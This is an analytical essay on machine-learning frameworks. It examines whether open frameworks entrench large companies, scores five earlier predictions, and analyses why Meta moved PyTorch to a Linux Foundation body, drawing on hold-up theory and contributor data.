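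Probabilistic programming is a partial test. Uber built Pyro, a free tool for it, on top of PyTorch, and Google released TensorFlow Probability. Neither had nearly as much support as PyTorch, but their users could use the same frameworks and chips as everyone else. Employers still advertised few jobs in probabilistic programming, so better tools alone don't seem to be enough. Planning is a harder case because frameworks mainly compute derivatives, which are of little use in a search through separate actions. Dean and Monga described TensorFlow as far more general than deep learning, but most of the help they offered for other methods was for algorithms that rely on derivatives.

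The feedback could exist even if nobody intended it. Google and Meta already used deep learning in their products and built tools for their own needs. By giving the tools away, they made it easier for others to do the same kind of work, but gave less help to researchers with other interests.

### Does openness entrench large companies?

Widder and colleagues go further, arguing that large companies can use openness to entrench their dominance. A framework's owner can ensure that outsiders' models fit easily into its own systems. Meta can quickly turn academic work written in PyTorch into products, and Google designed TensorFlow to work well with the TPUs it rents out. Students learn the owner's way of working, which gives it "significant indirect power" over the field. Free code also doesn't remove the main barrier to building large models, which is that few organisations can afford the computing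 power.

Widder and colleagues cite Langenkamp and Yue, along with an essay by Whittaker, for the point about indirect power, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their evidence is much stronger for the claim that openness fails to remove the large companies' advantages than for the claim that it adds to them. Free frameworks don't give a small laboratory ten thousand GPUs, but if the frameworks were closed, the laboratory would still lack the GPUs and would also have to buy or write a framework.

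In *Google Sprints Ahead in AI Building Blocks, Leaving Rivals Wary* (2016), Ed Lazowska, a University of Washington computer scientist who had advised Microsoft's research laboratory, said people were worried that "Google's going to own the show". He pointed to a network effect, in which a framework becomes more attractive as more people use it. The history of TensorFlow is the best reply to that worry. A network effect protects a leader only while users think its product is good enough, and most researchers left TensorFlow even though Google also had money and an early lead.

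This reply answers only part of the argument, because researchers moved from one large company's framework to another's. Nvidia also profited whichever they chose, partly because its programming system, CUDA, is closed and runs only on its chips. Nvidia's entrenched position owes more to scarce hardware and closed software than to free frameworks. To show that openness itself made large companies stronger, Widder and colleagues would need to compare those companies' position with what it would have been if they had kept their frameworks private. Widder and colleagues take no general position on whether openness is good or bad, and they accept that it lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend AI systems.

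### Five predictions

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell ended their summary with five predictions, which they called ambiguous and mostly intuitive. Most run into 2027, but as of December 2026 it is fairly clear which are likely to come true.

| Prediction | Probability given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and JAX will be two of the top three frameworks outside China in January 2027, according to Papers with Code | 75% | The named source has closed; probably right in substance |
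| Python will be the most popular language for machine learning in 2027 | 90% | Almost certainly right |
| ONNX will become the dominant intermediate representation | 70% | Probably wrong |
| None of the five largest publicly disclosed language models will be open source between 2023 and 2027 | 80% | Wrong if published weights count as open source |
| The three most popular platforms for data tools will be largely proprietary in 2027 | 70% | Plausible, but no agreed ranking exists |

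The first prediction was modest. JAX was already the third of the three main Western frameworks, so it only had to stay ahead of older ones that were losing users.

Facebook and Microsoft launched ONNX, a shared format for describing models, in 2017 so that developers could move models between frameworks. Developers still use it for that, but PyTorch has had a compiler with its own internal format since 2023, and JAX relies on Google's XLA compiler, which uses another. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell predicted the broader trend more accurately. They expected attention to move from frameworks to compilers, and quoted Chintala's remark that "the next war is compilers for the frameworks".

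Whether the fourth prediction holds depends on its wording. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and was then among the largest models of known size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so a ranking by disclosed size favours open models. But weights alone aren't enough to rebuild a model. Widder and colleagues describe a similar dispute over Llama 2, which Meta called open source although the Open Source Initiative disagreed.

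For the fifth, Widder and colleagues named Amazon Mechanical Turk, Sama and Scale AI as the best-known data-labelling platforms, all run for profit. That fits the prediction, but it describes the situation in 2023, and labelling is only one of the jobs that data tools do.

If we count the third and fourth predictions as wrong and the others as right, the average squared error of the five probabilities is 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. If we count ONNX as a success, the error falls to 0.18.

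## Why Meta gave PyTorch to a foundation

On 12 September 2022, weeks after Langenkamp and Yue's paper appeared, Meta announced that PyTorch would move to a new PyTorch Foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta would share the governing board with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If companies publish software partly to steer what others build, this move was strange, especially as Google owned PyTorch's main competitor. In *Igniting Innovation*, a study of how contributors responded to the change, Yue and Nagle (2025) report that Meta's leaders had named control over the technology's future as a reason for their original investment.

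### Access, control and hold-up

Yue and Nagle distinguish access rights, the freedom to use and modify a technology now, from control rights, the power to decide how it develops later. Meta did not change PyTorch's licence, so everyone's access rights stayed the same. But the foundation took over the project's website and GitHub repository, and Meta became one of several companies with a vote on strategy.

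Control rights matter to outsiders because of hold-up, the risk that a partner who controls a shared technology will exploit you after you have invested in it. Suppose a chip maker must spend 10 to make PyTorch run well on its chip and would then earn 15 from extra sales, a profit of 5. After the chip maker has spent the 10, PyTorch's owner threatens to drop support for the chip unless it gets half of the 15, perhaps as a discount on chips it buys. The chip maker can't recover the 10, so it accepts 7.5 rather than get nothing, and loses 2.5 overall. A chip maker that expects this won't invest, which also hurts the owner because PyTorch then runs well on one fewer chip.

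The chip maker may still invest if it thinks the threat unlikely. Let I be the investment, V the earnings, s the share the owner could take and h the probability that the owner takes it. Investing is worthwhile if

(1 − h · s) · V > I

With the numbers above, the chip maker invests if it thinks the chance of exploitation is below two in three. Neutral governance lowers h, so it should attract companies that distrusted Meta but make little difference to those that already felt safe.

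An open licence only partly protects a chip maker. The company could copy PyTorch and maintain its own version, but its customers would mostly keep using the official one. A company that builds an app with PyTorch faces less risk because it depends only on the commands that all users share, and it can keep running the version it has. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that the foundation would attract more work from chip makers than from application developers and cloud providers.

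### How contributors responded

To test this, they collected the contributions of 4,138 people to PyTorch's repositories between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. About a third worked for Meta, and 569 worked for other companies, including 265 at chip makers. A second sample, of 964 contributors from 72 outside firms, covers both PyTorch and TensorFlow.

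Meta and the Linux Foundation had talked privately for more than two years about moving PyTorch to a foundation, and had told a few other companies about the plan by spring 2022. Yue and Nagle therefore treated April to September 2022 as a transition and compared the two years before it with the year after. They mainly measured the share of a group's contributors who made at least one commit in a given month.

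Among contributors from outside firms, this share rose from 11.16% to 15.03%. Among people with no known company, it rose from 3.59% to 4.39%. The difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount:

(15.03 − 11.16) − (4.39 − 3.59) = 3.07 percentage points

Yue and Nagle describe the outside firms' increase as 25.7%, but they divide it by the later level. Dividing by the earlier level, as is usual, gives about 35%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7 points, so the overall increase is not statistically significant.

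The difference between types of company is much clearer. The table gives the average monthly share of active contributors, calculated from Yue and Nagle's regression results. It leaves out Meta's staff on PyTorch, Google's on TensorFlow and the few people who worked on both.

| Framework | Employer | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Chip makers | 10.2% | 19.9% |
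| PyTorch | Other outside firms | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| TensorFlow | Chip makers | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| TensorFlow | Other outside firms | 9.5% | 4.2% |

Chip makers' participation in PyTorch roughly doubled, although Yue and Nagle put the increase at 47%. Application developers and cloud providers became slightly less active, but not by enough to rule out chance.

They also report that Meta's participation fell sharply after the announcement. The fall was mostly a return to normal, since the monthly share of active Meta contributors was 12.1% before the transition, 15.8% during it and 12.4% afterwards. Relative to people with no known company, the decline is statistically significant only if the comparison starts later, for example in April 2021. The abstract of an earlier version (Nagle 2024) called the decrease in Meta's contributions "significant", while the 2025 draft calls it "small". Overall,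 PyTorch gained very little activity from the change.

### Did the foundation cause the increase?

The evidence covers only one project's transfer, and Meta chose the date. The transfer affected every PyTorch contributor at the same time, so anything else that made chip makers more interested in PyTorch during 2022 could have produced the same pattern.

Yue and Nagle list Apple, for example, with Google and Intel among the chip makers whose contributions grew most. But PyTorch could already use the graphics chips in Apple's computers by May 2022, so Apple must have decided to do much of the work before then. Apple also wasn't one of the foundation's first members. PyTorch 2.0 followed in March 2023 with a new compiler, which gave chip makers another reason to write code.

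ChatGPT also appeared at the end of 2022 and increased demand for AI chips. Yue and Nagle therefore compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which faced the same demand but stayed under Google's control. The gap between chip makers and other firms moved in the chip makers' favour by about 11.6 points on PyTorch and 1.8 points on TensorFlow. The 9.8-point difference is statistically significant.

Outside firms had already begun to leave TensorFlow before the foundation existed, so we can't use TensorFlow directly to infer what would have happened to PyTorch without the foundation. Yue and Nagle's comparison makes a weaker assumption, that the gap between chip makers and other firms would otherwise have changed equally on both frameworks. Whether this is plausible depends on how we measure the gap. In percentage points, it hardly changed on TensorFlow. But other firms' activity there fell by more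 than half, while chip makers' fell by a fifth. The ratio of chip makers' activity to other firms' therefore rose to 1.8 times its earlier level on TensorFlow, compared with 2.3 times on PyTorch. On this measure, the change of governance would explain only about a 27% increase in the ratio.

The result is also weaker where control changed. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that the foundation took technical control of only the main PyTorch repository, not the dozens of related ones. When they analysed the main repository alone, the estimate fell from 9.8 to 6.3 points and was significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for the number of commits was not significant even at that level. Almost all of Google's work went into a separate repository, the add-on that runs PyTorch on its TPUs. Yue and Nagle argue that outsiders would not have noticed this legal detail. That is plausible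 for an individual volunteer but less so for a chip company deciding whether to trust the project.

Participation rose by about 15 points at chip makers without a seat, and therefore a vote, on the first board, but by only 5 or 6 at those with one. Nvidia, which had a seat, contributed less than before. These results could still fit the theory. Nvidia's chips were so widely used that Meta could hardly have dropped support for them, so Nvidia already had little to fear. Smaller chip makers could gain from the end of Meta's sole control even without a vote. But Yue and Nagle offered the explanation for Nvidia after seeing the result, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

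They also tested whether chip makers were just replacing departing Meta engineers. After dividing the code into 158 areas, they found that outside firms tended to do more where Meta did more, the opposite of what replacement would produce. But they left out areas where either side had no contributors before or after the change, which excludes any area that Meta abandoned completely, where replacement would be easiest to see.

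Layoffs may be a simpler explanation for Meta's own decline. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 the following March. Yue and Nagle don't claim to have measured the foundation's effect on Meta, because Meta planned the change itself.

Nagle's laboratory receives money from GitHub and from the Linux Foundation, which took over PyTorch. Yue and Nagle disclose this and say that neither organisation had a role in the research. Their finding that total activity barely grew was not favourable to the foundation, so bias in its favour is less of a worry than the problems with the comparison. Chip makers probably did more work on PyTorch from 2022, and hold-up is a reasonable explanation for part of the increase, but we can't tell from the study how large that part is.

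### Why other companies donate projects

Osborne's study of AI projects donated to the Linux Foundation provides context for Meta's decision. Maintainers of 16 of the 43 projects answered his questionnaire, and he interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

All 16 maintainers who answered the questionnaire said attracting new contributors was an important incentive. Wider adoption mattered to 88%, open governance to 81%, a better reputation for the company to 75% and influence over industry standards to 63%. Interviewees described open governance mainly as a way to get the other benefits. The maintainer of Ludwig, a model-building tool that began at Uber, said companies prefer not to contribute to a project that a possible competitor started. This supports the hold-up theory with a case unrelated to PyTorch, though companies may also simply dislike helping a rival.

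The maintainers of Kedro, a data tool from a consulting firm, had clients who asked what would happen if the team disappeared. A foundation can reassure such clients that the software will outlive the company's interest in it. App developers might care about this even if they don't fear hold-up.

Of the 16 respondents, 44% said that the decision to donate came from managers, 38% that it came from developers, and 13% that it came from people with both roles. The difference between managers and developers is one respondent. The respondents were maintainers, so they may have known less about the managers' side.

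None of PyTorch's maintainers answered the questionnaire. Maintainers of other projects, who were competitors or colleagues, guessed that Meta wanted to attract investment from the new board members or to eliminate TensorFlow, and one thought the move "was actually made to destroy TensorFlow". TensorFlow had already lost most researchers by then, so any such plan must have been aimed at businesses. Osborne worked as a contractor for the Linux Foundation, which may have made maintainers more willing to talk to him but also more reluctant to criticise the foundation.

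Soumith Chintala, PyTorch's co-creator, hints that engineers helped bring about the donation. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) lists "transitioning it to industry stakeholdership" among the parts of his job he loved. He doesn't say there whether he proposed the idea or carried out somebody else's.

### What Meta gave up

Meta may have valued adoption more than control. Most of what it gained from PyTorch, such as outside research it could use immediately, did not depend on owning the project. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022), Meta gave the foundation the mission of driving "adoption of AI tooling" and said that more than 80% of researchers at major machine learning conferences already used PyTorch. PyTorch therefore had little room to grow among researchers, and more to gain from businesses and from support for more kinds of chips. Meta buys chips in enormous numbers,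 and it can bargain with several chipmakers if PyTorch runs well on all their products.

Yue and Nagle speculate that control had also become less valuable to Meta. When Meta started PyTorch, nobody knew how companies would make money from AI, and control let Meta adapt the software to whatever it turned out to need. By 2022 the uses were clearer, so this flexibility was worth less. The explanation fits the timing, but it would also fit almost any project that a company gives away after six years.

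Meta also kept much informal control. It promised in its announcement that PyTorch's technical governance would not change and that the maintainers would still decide on features and releases, while the board would handle business matters. Yue and Nagle report that as late as July 2024, only Meta employees could merge a change into PyTorch, because the public code mirrored an internal version that ran Meta's products.

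Let W be the value to Meta of full control, k the fraction of it that Meta expected to keep through its engineers, and G its gain from the donation. Giving PyTorch away made sense if

G > (1 − k) · W

If full control was worth $100 million and Meta expected to keep 80% of it, a gain of just over $20 million would have made the transfer worthwhile. But Meta couldn't count on both keeping a large share of control (k) and gaining a lot from the transfer (G), because chip makers had less reason to feel safe the more control Meta kept. It could have both only if outsiders mainly feared drastic acts, such as removing support for their chips, and didn't mind Meta's engineers making everyday decisions. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that companies brought concerns about chip support to the board.

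Meta's informal control depends partly on who works there. Chintala left the company in November 2025 but formally remained lead core maintainer until the following May, when the core maintainers voted to replace him with Alban Desmaison, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. So the post did not return to Meta when he left. But a vote is only weak evidence of independence if most of the voters work for one company, and Meta still employed at least one core maintainer, Joe Spisak, in 2026.

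The remaining explanation is that Meta wanted to share costs. It said in 2022 that it had committed "hundreds of engineers" to PyTorch, and it welcomed "additional investments" from its new partners. If, for example, 300 engineers cost $300,000 each, Meta would spend $90 million a year, and persuading others to do a tenth of the work would save it $9 million. The job cuts of 2022 may have made Meta keener to finish its talks with the Linux Foundation, but they can't be why it began to consider the move, because the talks had started at least two years earlier.

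Other companies now pay for some of the work. Every change to PyTorch must pass automatic tests on many kinds of machine, which takes a lot of expensive hardware. In February 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) said that these tests would not be sustainable without engineers, equipment and expertise from members and partners including Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. The foundation then had 33 members, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Nebius, a cloud company, joined at the platinum level in October, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026).

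Chip makers still have strong reasons to take part. Mark Collier, the foundation's executive director, told The Stack in *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* that "Nobody wants to ship a new GPU accelerator without support in PyTorch and vLLM". vLLM is a program for running language models. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board*, Google's representative on the board in 2025 led the teams that make PyTorch work on TPUs. An executive of the start-up Lightning AI chairs the technical council that now coordinates the projects, and one of the council's working groups is devoted to chips.

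A foundation doesn't guarantee an even spread of power. Collier helped found OpenStack, a free system for running cloud computers. In the OpenInfra Foundation's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, he writes that foundations exist "not to centralize control" but to provide neutral ground. Yet Osborne cites research showing that about a tenth of the companies involved in OpenStack made 80% of its commits. Companies that can afford more engineers will usually have more influence, whatever the voting rules.

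The PyTorch Foundation has also taken in other projects since 2025, and its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports that it hosted six by mid-2026. In April 2026 Meta contributed one of the newest, Helion, a tool for writing the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Helion as a Foundation-Hosted Project* (2026). By then Meta had had more than three years to see what it lost by giving up formal control of PyTorch, and it was willing to do the same with a smaller project.
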